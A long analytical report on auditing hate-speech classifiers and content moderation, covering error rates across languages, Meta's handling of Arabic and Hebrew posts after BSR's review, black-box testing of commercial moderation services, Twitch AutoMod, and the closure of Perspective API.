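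| Turkish (unsupported by Perspective) | 31% | not covered | 7% |
| United States | 53% or 59% | not tested | 12% |
| India | 62% | not tested | 43% |
| Nigeria | 44% | not tested | 9% |
| Kenya | 32% | not tested | 9% |

The paper gives two different figures for the English academic data. The margins of error are wide because 20,000 tweets contain few hateful ones, with only 31 in the Kenyan sample.

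A high *HateCheck* score is weak evidence of how well a classifier will perform on a real platform. One English model that Facebook had published scored 98.7% on *HateCheck* but 4.2% on real English tweets. The language models that Wang and Song tested in 2026 also did very well on *HateCheck*, but that result alone doesn't show how precise they would be on a platform.

Tonneau and colleagues report that the best models averaged 23.1% for the European languages and 9.3% for the others. French and Spanish account for most of that gap, since English did no better than Arabic. Performance was closely related to whether the academic datasets for a language or country cover the groups that people there attack (a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples). In the German sample, for example, up to two-thirds of the hate was aimed at political groups, which few academic datasets cover. A shortage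 of training data doesn't explain the gap, because English has the most.

The paper compares the groups attacked in all hateful tweets with those attacked in the hateful tweets that the best model missed, meaning those outside the top 1% of its scores. Attacks on political groups were over-represented among the misses in 10 of the 12 samples, and attacks based on gender in 7. Attacks based on religion were under-represented in 10 and those based on race in 8. The paper doesn't give average precision for each target group.

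The political result depends partly on whether the definition of hate speech covers attacks on political groups. *HATEDAY* counts "Greens are vermin" as hate speech, while none of *HateCheck*'s seven groups is political. If a platform's policy didn't protect political groups, an auditor would count many of those misses as correct decisions.

The team tested only public models, as they stood in August 2024, and the two general-purpose language models among them were small. Platforms have private models and extra information, such as an account's history, so their systems may be considerably more precise. Tonneau and colleagues complain that platforms leave detailed performance figures out of their transparency reports or present them in ways that are hard to interpret.

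### What happens after a flag

With precision this low, a platform that doesn't want to remove thousands of harmless posts needs people to check the flags. The share of all posts they have to read is

*S* = recall × prevalence / precision

For most of the samples, reviewing the top 1% of tweets would catch only 20% to 40% of the hateful tweets. Catching more than 80% would mean reviewing at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million English tweets a day. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each tweet and worked seven hours a day, that would take about 6,000 reviewers.

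The classifier's threshold for flagging posts can depend on staffing as much as on views about free speech. If a crisis sharply increases the number of posts but not the number of reviewers, managers can raise the threshold and miss more abuse, let the queue grow, or let the model remove posts on its own. The auditor should ask for a history of the thresholds, including who changed them, for which countries and why.

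The auditor also needs to know what the platform does when the classifier flags a post. The platform may delete the post, show it to fewer people or add a strike to the account, and enough strikes can restrict everything the person posts. Two platforms with the same false positive rate can therefore do very different amounts of harm.

Appeals correct some of these errors, but they are a poor way to count them. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts, 100 of the writers appeal and 80 win. The platform could report 80 mistakes when it made 1,000. Writers also can't appeal a reduction in visibility if they were never told about it.

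Some languages may have no classifier to audit. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) describes internal company documents on India, where Facebook never flagged anti-Muslim hate speech from a Hindu nationalist group because it lacked moderators and filters that could handle Hindi and Bengali. A test of Facebook's English classifier would not have revealed this gap.

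Both the model and the posts change over time. Retraining may change the distribution of the model's scores, so that a threshold of 0.9 removes twice as many posts as before. People also invent insults that no model has been trained on. An auditor can rerun a fixed set of test posts after each update to see whether the model has changed. Every few months, the auditor can also label a new random sample to see whether the model's errors on current posts have changed.

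### Finding the stage where groups diverge

Most audits compare the final decisions for different groups. But a moderation system processes a post in several steps before making a decision, and unequal treatment can start at any of them. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) tests three of these steps separately.

The test used a published classifier for TikTok clips, rebuilt from its description and code. It looks for content unsuitable for children, such as adult material and suicide, rather than hate speech, and it isn't TikTok's own system. One program transcribes the speech in a clip and another reads any on-screen text. The classifier combines the resulting text with frames from the video. The test set had 790 clips, of which 482 were in Vietnamese, 234 in English and 74 in no language the software could identify.

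They first examined how the text was prepared. The classifier cuts off each clip's text after 64 word pieces, the fragments into which the software splits words. The median Vietnamese clip kept 57.4% of its text and the median English clip 76.2%, a difference that was narrowly statistically significant.

Subasi and Chudziak attribute this to how the software splits words, because Vietnamese needs 6.9% more pieces per character. That seems too small to be the main cause. Under a 64-piece limit, a clip that keeps 57.4% of its text has about 111 pieces and one that keeps 76.2% has about 84, so the median Vietnamese clip had about a third more pieces. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from Vietnamese clips containing more text. The researchers found no significant difference in the amount of text, but there may still have been one.

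In the second stage, they tested whether a clip's language could be identified from the classifier's internal numbers. A simple model could identify it from the numbers for the text (an F1 score of 0.71, against 0.30 by chance) but not from those for the video. The text result is unsurprising because Vietnamese and English text look different. A classifier can also encode this difference without using it to classify clips.

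The third stage was the decision:

| Language | Safe clips | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 142 | 14 | 9.9% |
| English | 46 | 4 | 8.7% |
| Not identified | 12 | 2 | 16.7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. But with 12 clips in the last group, the test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one observed, so the lack of significance is not evidence that the decisions are fair.

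They also removed the video to see whether it caused the gap. The gap fell to zero, but only because the classifier then flagged every clip. An auditor who looked only at the gap might have mistaken this for an improvement.

Nobody knows yet whether the text lost to truncation changes any decisions, because the researchers didn't retrain the classifier with a higher limit. Truncation is still useful to check early, because the auditor can measure it on every clip without labelling them, and an engineer can change the limit in an afternoon. The same goes for other preparation steps in hate-speech detection, such as automatic translation and language identification.

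### BSR's review of Meta

The best-documented review of moderation in actual use covers Facebook and Instagram during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, recommended an independent examination of whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which published the result as *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (BSR, 2022).

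BSR worked on its report from September 2021 to April 2022. Its staff interviewed Meta employees and affected people in Israel, Palestine and elsewhere, read internal documents, analysed data on how Meta had handled Arabic and Hebrew posts, and reviewed individual removals and account restrictions. This work covers most of what the PwC assessment left out. But BSR did not test the classifiers on labelled posts, and its report contains no error rates. BSR judged Meta's data good enough to check trends against the interviews but not to publish. It also states in a disclaimer that readers should not consider the findings an audit.

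BSR found errors of both kinds in both languages, but in different proportions:

| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Main problem | Wrongful removals and penalties, more per user than in Hebrew | Violating posts left up |
| Automatic detection | A classifier for "hostile speech" | No such classifier |
| Human review | Posts may have gone to reviewers who didn't know the dialect | Meta had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and moderators in the weeks before |
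| Errors the other way | Praise of Hamas and incitement against Israelis left up | Israeli accounts wrongly restricted |

The inequality arose partly because there was a classifier for Arabic but not for the other language. Even a thorough test of the Arabic classifier would have missed this.

This evidence is weaker than a comparison of error rates. Wrongful removals per user can be higher for one group because its members post more, or post more about subjects that trigger the filters. BSR acknowledges that it had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules, and that missed violations are harder to measure than wrongful removals. It concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and their ability to share what was happening to them.

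BSR found no evidence that Meta or individual employees had set out to harm or favour any group. It did find unintentional bias, meaning policies that look neutral but affect some people differently. Meta bans praise of organisations on its list of dangerous groups. The list draws on American terrorism designations, which fall disproportionately on Muslim organisations. Hamas governs Gaza, so Palestinians were more likely than Israelis to break the ban while discussing their own politics, and the penalties were especially steep.

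BSR also thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic. The dialect is less common in the training data, and the reviewers who labeled the data may not have understood it. The classifiers would then have learned the reviewers' mistakes, much as classifiers trained on the Davidson tweets learned to treat African American English as offensive.

Some of the damage did not involve a classifier. A worker at an outside contractor copied terms from an American sanctions list into a list of blocked hashtags, which stopped Instagram and Facebook users from finding posts tagged #AlAqsa. The term on the sanctions list referred to an armed group, but people were using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. On the busiest days, up to ten times as many cases as usual needed review, and Meta didn't have enough Arabic- and Hebrew-speaking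 reviewers. Wrongful strikes accumulated on accounts, reduced their visibility, and stayed unless the user appealed.

### A classifier that Meta marked "complete"

BSR made 21 recommendations. In *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact* (September 2022), Sissons, Meta's director of human rights, committed the company to implementing ten of them, partly implementing four, and studying the feasibility of six. Meta would take no action on the last. Sissons also wrote that Meta had already launched a Hebrew hostile-speech classifier, which would "significantly improve" its ability to handle sudden surges of posts that break its rules.

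A year later, Meta (2023) marked the recommendation on Hebrew classifiers as complete. On 27 September, 7amleh (2023), a Palestinian digital-rights group, welcomed the classifier but called on Meta to fully implement all of BSR's recommendations. The surge came when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October.

Shtaya (2023), a digital rights campaigner and critic of Meta, says in *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism* that the company admitted internally that it hadn't been using the Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments, because it lacked the data. The journalists Purnell, Schechner and Horwitz (2023), who saw internal documents, likewise report in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* that some of Meta's tools didn't have enough Hebrew data to work effectively.

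Both statements can be true, because Meta had launched a classifier but wasn't using it everywhere. An auditor who checks whether a company has followed a recommendation should therefore ask which products the new tool covers and how many posts it has acted on. In November 2023, Facebook also approved ads that 7amleh had submitted to test Facebook's screening. The Intercept (2023) could not establish whether the hostile-speech classifiers screen ads.

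Meta's systems normally had to be 80% certain that an Instagram comment broke the rules before removing it. After 7 October, Meta also lowered this threshold to 40% for comments from Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories, and later to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone. Some Muslim employees objected that the company was contradicting its promise to treat everyone equally. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, Meta said that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, so it needed a lower threshold to get the same results there as elsewhere.

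That explanation relies on one idea of equal treatment, that readers everywhere should see about the same amount of abuse. This idea disadvantages people who write harmless comments. If the percentages were accurate, between 60% and 75% of the comments that scored from 25% to 40% were harmless. Instagram removed comments in that range if they came from Ramallah but left them up if they came from Tel Aviv or Beirut. If BSR was right about Palestinian Arabic, the percentages were probably least accurate where Meta relied on them most.

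The changes affected posts as well as comments. Oversight Board material in CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, describes a similar change to the classifier for graphic and violent content. This change increased automatic removals of posts from Israel and Gaza in every language.

Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) documents 1,050 cases from October and November in which Instagram or Facebook removed or suppressed peaceful posts. All but one of the posts supported the Palestinians. The organisation had publicly asked people to send examples, and it warns that its cases don't show how removals were distributed overall. Most of the posts were in English, so problems with Arabic dialects can't explain most of the removals.

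The cases are better evidence about appeals. In more than 300 of them, users showed that they couldn't appeal because the appeal function didn't work. Meta told Human Rights Watch that in busy periods it may not be able to review everything, and that people outside the European Union had no way to appeal when it made a post less visible.

### Three progress reports and a reply

Meta published updates on BSR's recommendations in 2023, 2024 and 2025. These are the ones that matter most for measuring and correcting errors:

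| Recommendation | September 2023 | September 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have working Hebrew classifiers | Complete | | |
| Send Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect | In progress | In progress | Complete |
| Tell users exactly how a post broke the rules | In progress | In progress | No further action |
| Track how much hate speech attacks each protected group | In progress | In progress | No further action |
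| Publish the number of government requests to remove posts that break Meta's rules | In progress | In progress | In progress |

Meta (2024) reported that after 7 October it had added moderation staff for Hebrew and sent Arabic posts to more suitable reviewers. It gave no figures for how accuracy had changed, possibly because it had none for some Hebrew decisions. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) describes a programme in which experts re-check a sample of moderation decisions and produce a score called "policy precision". The programme covered Arabic, English, Spanish and Thai, but the documents described scoring as "unfeasible" for part of the Hebrew decisions. A former employee blamed a lack of reviewers who knew Hebrew. Meta replied that it had several ways to measure accuracy in Hebrew, including checks by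 Hebrew speakers.

The same documents describe a bank of banned images that Meta's systems use to remove matching posts automatically. Some images were added by mistake and, according to the documents, there was no process for removing them. Meta disputed this, telling The Guardian that removing an image was relatively easy. While an image is in the bank by mistake, the system wrongly removes it every time somebody posts it, and testing a text classifier would not reveal the error.

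In October 2024, twelve civil-society groups told Meta in a letter, ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), that its response was insufficient. They accepted that the company had made important improvements but argued that it still removed too much content about Palestine and left up incitement in Hebrew. They asked for the Hebrew classifier's accuracy, precision and recall. Outsiders would have learned more from those figures, along with the threshold and sample behind them, than from the word "complete".

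Meta (2025) did not supply them in its final update. Meta counts 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented, one as in progress and four as closed without further action. It says it was already following four of the 16 before the review. "Complete" can also mean that Meta carried out only the part it had agreed to. For instance, BSR had asked Meta to assess whether a classifier for particular Arabic dialects was feasible. Meta completed this recommendation by doing the assessment and deciding to have its systems identify dialects instead.

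The main practical change is a system, launched in November 2024, that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and sends it to moderators likely to understand it. This addresses a cause of errors that BSR had identified, and there is good reason to think it helps. Meta says it expects fewer errors but doesn't report whether errors fell in the following year.

### Moderation at Meta since 2025

While those updates were appearing, in January 2025, Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct and announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and fraud. For less severe violations, it would mostly wait for a user to report the post, and it would require a higher level of confidence before its systems removed anything. This is the opposite of what it did in October 2023, and it should lead to fewer wrongful removals but more missed abuse.

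It's hard to say who bears that harm, because Meta stopped working on the measurement that would show it. BSR had recommended tracking how much hate speech targets each protected group after finding that Meta couldn't tell whether antisemitic posts had increased in May 2021. In its final update, Meta attributes the decision to limited resources and the priority of company-wide policy changes. Meta still can't tell from its own figures whether antisemitic or anti-Muslim posts have become more common since the rules changed.

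Outside groups can give only a partial answer. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reported 253 items to Instagram after the policy change. Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* reports that Instagram removed 11 accounts and eight posts, and replied in 20 cases that it lacked the capacity to review the report. The League chose the items, so these figures don't estimate recall. Some of the items may also have been allowed under the new rules. But when a platform relies on users' reports, leaving them unread is a failure of the system, whatever the posts contained.

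Hutchinson reported that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026, and that the company plans to replace 90% of its review staff. In November, Harrison Dupré reported, Meta employees complained about wrongful removals.

BSR's recommendation to send posts in Palestinian Arabic to reviewers who know the dialect helps only while people are reviewing posts. If a language model takes over, an auditor has to test that model on the dialect from scratch. Meta would also need to keep some dialect speakers to label random samples of the model's decisions, because a second AI system that checks the first may share its mistakes.

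## What can outsiders find without the company's cooperation?

Meta did not publish its Hebrew classifier's precision and recall when civil-society groups asked for them. Outsiders can measure a classifier's errors if they can submit their own texts and see the results. Several companies sell or give away this kind of access to their classifiers. Researchers have used it to measure serious errors but have had much less success explaining them.

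### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access. For a hate-speech classifier, they would work roughly like this:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's output for any text the auditor submits | Measure error rates on labelled posts, or swap the group named in a sentence |
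| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probabilities behind an answer | Search more efficiently for posts that the classifier gets wrong |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights | Look inside the model for features that track a dialect or a group |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, the company's own test results and help from its staff | Trace an error to its source, such as the labellers' instructions |

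An auditor can have some kinds of access without others. BSR had access to Meta's documents and staff but ran no labelled posts through the classifiers, while the PwC team had the model and its training data. Outsiders who test a commercial service can usually only query it.

Auditors can use queries to prove that a classifier has a fault, but not to rule faults out. Suppose an auditor submits 300 harmless posts in a dialect and the classifier flags none of them. If its false positive rate for such posts were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time. So the auditor can be fairly confident only that the rate is below 1%, and only for posts like those submitted. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test can change the model's answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying problem. Developers could easily do this with *HateCheck*, since anyone can download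 it.

Casper and colleagues argue that access to a model's internals can give stronger assurance. They give the example of a language model that might pander to its users' politics. If nobody can tell from the model's internal numbers whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model can hardly be treating the two differently. The same reasoning would apply to a classifier and dialect, but only if the classifier's internal numbers contained no information about dialect. In the RoBERTa experiments, making dialect harder to identify barely narrowed the gap in false positive rates.

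*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more positive about queries and calls them the minimum that every auditor should have. A classifier's outputs are direct evidence of how it behaves, while a skewed training set shows only that it might behave badly. The same queries work on a rival product, or on the same product after the company has replaced the model. The paper includes the caveat that queries can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. But it expresses doubt that auditors often need full access, because an audit designed around one system's internals is hard to repeat on others.

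The paper also compares an audit to a statistical test, in which one side bears the burden of proof. If the starting assumption is that a classifier treats two dialects equally, an outsider with too few queries can't show otherwise, and the company passes. If the starting assumption is that it treats them unequally, the company has to supply the evidence. Since the company controls access, the choice of assumption can decide the result.

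Companies often resist giving auditors deeper access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest keeping the model on the company's servers and letting auditors test it through a special interface. Auditors could also work on site under confidentiality agreements, much as nuclear inspectors visit facilities.

### Five commercial services in 2024

Hartmann and colleagues tested moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Jigsaw's Perspective. Each service returns several scores for a comment. The researchers used four datasets of labelled texts and compared results for eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people.

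Their first experiment measured error rates. These are the results on ToxiGen, a largely machine-written set of veiled hate and harmless statements, and on Civil Comments, a set of longer comments from news sites:

| Service | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 51.9% | 7.2% | 8.1% | 7.5% |
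| Google | 35.5% | 39.1% | 1.8% | 58.4% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 20.4% |
| OpenAI | about 54% (printed as 33.2%) | 5.6% | 25.6% | 17.1% |
| Perspective | 75.4% | 1.2% | 20.9% | 3.3% |

The printed miss rate of 33.2% for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. Half the texts were hateful, so that miss rate and the false positive rate of 5.6% would give an accuracy of about 81%, but the paper gives 70.3%. With the same false positive rate, a miss rate of 53.8% would match that accuracy. The other four services' figures for ToxiGen are consistent.

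Perspective missed three-quarters of the veiled hate but almost never flagged a harmless statement. Its AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught much more of the hate. The miss rate an outsider publishes therefore depends partly on the threshold the outsider chose. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that threshold settings caused some of the errors, and they criticise most of the companies for giving customers little advice on how to choose one.

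Google's service had the opposite problem. ToxiGen included 400 texts about Jewish people, 200 of them hateful, and the service flagged 385, so at least 185 of the flags were wrong. The researchers acknowledge that Google may have preferred caution because it expected people to check the flags. But checking 385 of the 400 texts would have saved a moderator almost no work, and a website that automatically deleted flagged comments would have removed nearly all discussion of Jewish people.

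The researchers balanced hateful and harmless texts in their tests, which makes precision look far better than it would be on a platform. On Civil Comments, about 92% of Amazon's flags were correct. If only 1% of the comments had been hateful, 11% of its flags would have been correct at the same error rates.

The second experiment tested 34 neutral terms for marginalised groups by swapping each with a term for the corresponding dominant group, in about 25,700 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts. For most marginalised groups, sentences got higher hate scores than the same sentences about the dominant group. The difference was largest for LGBTQIA+ people. "Gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, which could take a harmless post from 0.30 to 0.54. But sentences about Latino people usually scored lower than the same sentences about white people. That may mean the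 services were trained on too few attacks on Latino people to recognise them.

For Google, the two experiments gave conflicting results. Its high false positive rates had led the researchers to expect a strong bias against Muslims, but swapping the terms revealed no such bias. They suggest that related words, such as "Islam", may have triggered the false positives, but they could not confirm this.

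For the third experiment, the researchers used SHAP to find the words behind the errors. This took more than a million of the project's five million queries, and two of the services needed two weeks of continuous requests. Words such as "gay" and "muslim" made the services more likely to flag harmless texts, while "lucky", "health" and "brave" made them less likely to flag hateful ones. Of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's false positives, 26 were identity terms. The team saved queries by analysing only misclassified texts, so the lists can't show how often the same words contributed to correct classifications.

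Two of the researchers then read about 2,000 of the errors. They judged that between 7% and 12% of each service's supposed misses weren't hateful, and they were unsure about another 12% to 18%. Some of the measured errors were therefore mistakes in the datasets' labels.

All of this testing took place between March and August 2024, and the services have changed since. OpenAI now offers a moderation model that handles images as well as text, and the model's name stays the same when OpenAI changes it to a new version. Perspective is about to close. The 2024 error rates are therefore poor evidence of what a customer would get today.

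At least one of the weaknesses persists in newer systems. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested general-purpose language models and specialised moderation models, including OpenAI's, on slurs that members of a group had reclaimed. The models agreed poorly with human labels (kappa −0.10 to 0.30). They mostly put reclaimed and derogatory uses in the same categories, and the specialised models were not consistently better.

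### Testing a working platform

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested how Twitch, a live-streaming site, moderates chat messages. They wanted a platform with adjustable machine-learning filters where they could post hate speech without anyone else seeing it. Of the 43 large platforms they surveyed, only Twitch and Reddit qualified.

They set up their own private streams and ran three bots. One posted messages, one recorded those that appeared in the chat, and one recorded those that Twitch's AutoMod tool blocked, along with the category it gave as the reason. They sent about 300,000 messages in December 2024 and January 2025. Twitch kept banning the bots, so the team had to create 30 developer accounts. These were the results with the relevant filters at their strictest setting:

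| Dataset | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC (real posts) | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate (written to fool classifiers) | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen (veiled hate) | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (veiled hate) | 6% | 3% |
| All messages | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod did no better than chance, because it blocked hateful and harmless messages at the same rate. The 19% on SBIC is harder to excuse, because Shukla's team counted a post as hateful only if it had the highest possible offensiveness rating. AutoMod was therefore missing posts that every annotator had rated offensive.

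To test what triggered AutoMod, the researchers took 110 offensive messages that it had missed and replaced the name of each group with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. They also had a language model write educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive expressions. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow such uses when the intent is clear. The two tests are strong evidence that AutoMod blocked messages for containing particular words, largely regardless of how those words were used.

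Earlier messages in the chat did not change what AutoMod blocked. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages when the bot sent them alone, and the same 35 when the bot mixed in 100 harmless ones.

Some messages, however, reached neither of the recording bots. Most of these messages contained slurs, so Shukla and colleagues suspect that an undocumented filter removes them before AutoMod runs, but they can't confirm this from outside. Casper and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of black-box testing, because an outsider sees only the combined result of all of a system's parts.

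The test also broke Twitch's terms of service. The team considered it lawful under an American court case, *Sandvig v. Barr*, and told Twitch about their findings before publishing. Researchers in other countries might not have that legal protection. Most platforms lack a private space for such tests, so an auditor there would have to post hate speech where real users could see it.

### Two tests of one service

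Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, compared two classifiers in *Evaluation in Online Safety* (2024) because it wanted to know which safety measures reduce hate speech. Researchers often study this by running a classifier on posts from before and after a change. Ofcom found that none of the studies it reviewed had checked whether a ready-made classifier worked on their own data.

Ofcom therefore ran Perspective and an academic classifier called HateXplain on a set of labelled posts:

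| Classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 79% | 13% |
| HateXplain | 78% | 78% |

The comparison favoured HateXplain because its developers had trained it on posts from the same collection. Ofcom acknowledges this and notes that Perspective might do far better on other data. Perspective's performance also varied with the group targeted. It was worse at separating hateful from normal posts about Hispanic people than about refugees.

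A study that used Perspective on posts like these would miss 87% of the hate speech. If users responded to a platform's new warning message by replacing slurs with veiled insults, Perspective's scores would probably show a large fall in hate speech, even if the number of attacks had stayed the same.

Hartmann and colleagues also ran Perspective on posts from the HateXplain collection, but found a recall of about 79%. They used the highest of several relevant scores for each post, which makes a flag more likely. The two teams may also have set different thresholds (Ofcom's paper doesn't give its threshold) or counted different posts as hateful, and Jigsaw may have changed the model between the tests. Both results could be correct, but they give very different impressions of Perspective, so an outside audit should publish its threshold, the date of its test and exactly which scores it used.

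### How far do language-model moderators agree?

A platform that replaces its classifier with a language model still has to choose a model. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences: four general-purpose language models, two specialised moderation services and Perspective. They built the hateful sentences by combining the same insults and calls for harm with the names of 125 groups, so every group appeared in otherwise identical sentences.

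The average score for hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For attacks on Christians, the scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.97, and for attacks on "woke people" from 0.42 to 0.94. Scores varied more between systems for attacks based on education level or interests than for attacks based on race or sexual orientation.

These differences don't directly measure how many decisions would change, because a score of 0.6 can mean different things in two systems and a platform could set a different threshold for each. Perspective's score also measures toxicity, not hate speech. Some of the disagreement is about policy, since many platforms' rules don't protect people for being "woke" and the researchers deliberately gave the language models no definition of hate speech. But a platform that switched systems and kept its old threshold could unintentionally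 change what its users may say.

Studies that compare decisions instead of scores find more agreement. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) had six language models label posts about American elections. Pairs of models had an average kappa of 0.62 for hate speech, compared with 0.75 for conspiracy theories and 0.53 for satire. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compared language models with human moderators on posts from the social network Bluesky. The models matched Bluesky's moderation service 84% to 91% of the time on whether a post was rude, while human moderators matched each other 83% to 92% of the time.

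Those percentages look higher than kappa partly because they don't correct for chance. If two moderators each called a random 10% of posts rude, they would still agree on 82% of all posts.

When models disagree, it is often unclear which one is right. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that models handling both images and text usually gave the same label. Two of the researchers then judged the cases where the models differed, and their agreement on which decision was better was low (a kappa of 0.27). If an auditor treats one person's view as the correct answer in such cases, the audit measures how often a model agrees with that person.

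Models can agree and still be wrong. Wang and Song found that all four of their models got the same *HateCheck* sentence wrong 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Many of these sentences abused an individual without attacking a group. The models classified them as hate speech, but *HateCheck* uses a narrower definition. An auditor who checked one of the models against the other three would have seen all four agree on these sentences and would have missed the difference in definitions.

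### Getting more from fewer queries

Audits like these go out of date whenever a company changes its model, so outsiders need to be able to repeat them cheaply. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, present a method that chooses the most informative queries. It estimates how much better a classifier ranks comments about one group than comments about another:

Δ = AUC<sub>0</sub> − AUC<sub>1</sub>

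Here AUC<sub>0</sub> and AUC<sub>1</sub> are the AUCs for the two groups. The method works as follows:

1. The auditor starts with a large pool of comments that have labels for toxicity and for the group they mention, submits a small, varied sample, and records the scores.
2. On a separate computer, the auditor trains two stand-in models. Both have to roughly reproduce the recorded scores, but one makes the gap between the groups as large as it can and the other makes it as small as it can.
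3. The gaps in the two stand-ins give a range for the true gap. If they are 0.05 and 0.25, the estimate is 0.15, give or take 0.10.
4. The auditor submits the comments on which the stand-ins disagree most, because the answers should narrow the range fastest, and then returns to step 2.

The researchers tried this on a hate-speech classifier they had deliberately trained to treat marginalised groups worse, with a gap of about 0.14. The method needed 144 queries on average to get within 0.02 of the true gap, while a sample with a fixed mix of groups and labels needed 5,956. For an error of 0.05, the numbers were 80 and 452. The reduction was smaller for a commercial language model that guessed people's occupations from their biographies, where the method needed 340 queries and the fixed-mix sample needed 1,748 for an error of 0.02.

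The researchers knew the true gap, so they could tell when the estimate was close enough. A real auditor can judge only by the range and may need more queries to be sure. The auditor also needs thousands of labelled comments, whose labels may be biased. AUCs calculated within each group can hide false positives, so the auditor would have to adapt the method to detect them.

Using fewer queries can save very little money. At Microsoft's 2024 price of $0.40 per 1,000 calls, 5,956 queries would cost about $2.40. Needing fewer queries matters more to an auditor who wants to compare many groups every month, or who is testing a company that blocks heavy users, as Twitch did.

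### Perspective and its closure

Perspective shows how much outsiders can lose when they depend on a company's service. Jigsaw launched it in 2017, offered it free, and will close it on 31 December 2026. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and its customers included *The New York Times*. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 research papers that used or studied it. Researchers tested Perspective itself in 83 of them and used it as a tool in 140: 50 to measure toxicity in online discussions, 29 to filter training data for language models, and 61 to evaluate language models' output.

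Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers or a list of changes. It announced updates in an online group but said it couldn't cover all of them. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* describes how Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that tests whether language models produce toxic text. Although the texts were identical, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models ranked by the toxicity of their output.

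A researcher who tested one language model before the update and another after it could have concluded that the newer model was much safer, when only the measuring tool had changed. After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rerun the old tests to check. Its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets have been published, so later researchers can compare new classifiers with it on those texts. But they won't be able to get its scores for new sentences, so they can't run further identity swaps.

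Outsiders could measure Perspective's unequal treatment of groups but couldn't explain it. Several teams found that it flagged African American English too often. The cause could have been who labelled the training data, what instructions they had, or which texts they saw. Jigsaw never documented the labellers' backgrounds or how they worked, so more queries would not have identified the cause. Davidson and colleagues published the method and labels for their dataset, which allowed Sap and colleagues to trace a similar bias to the labels.

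A more basic problem arose when auditors used Perspective itself to measure toxicity. Suppose a developer uses Perspective to remove toxic texts from a language model's training data. The filter also removes many harmless posts in African American English, so the model learns less about the dialect. An auditor then checks the model's output with Perspective and finds very little toxicity, but can't see what the filter got wrong because the test makes the same mistakes. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* found this kind of circularity in some of the field's most influential datasets and benchmarks.

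The paper recommends that new evaluations use human labels where possible, along with classifiers that anyone can download and keep. A downloaded model doesn't change unless its user changes it, though it may still be biased. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so it uses Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. In the documentation, its developers warn of bias against vulnerable minorities.

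The authors also warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its competitors. Jigsaw published training data, descriptions of its models and its own tests for bias, so outsiders knew where to look for faults. Hartmann and colleagues found in 2024 that Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed less about their models and about what they counted as hate speech. A customer who chose the service with the fewest published faults might end up with the one researchers knew least about.

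## What do legally required audits of platforms examine?

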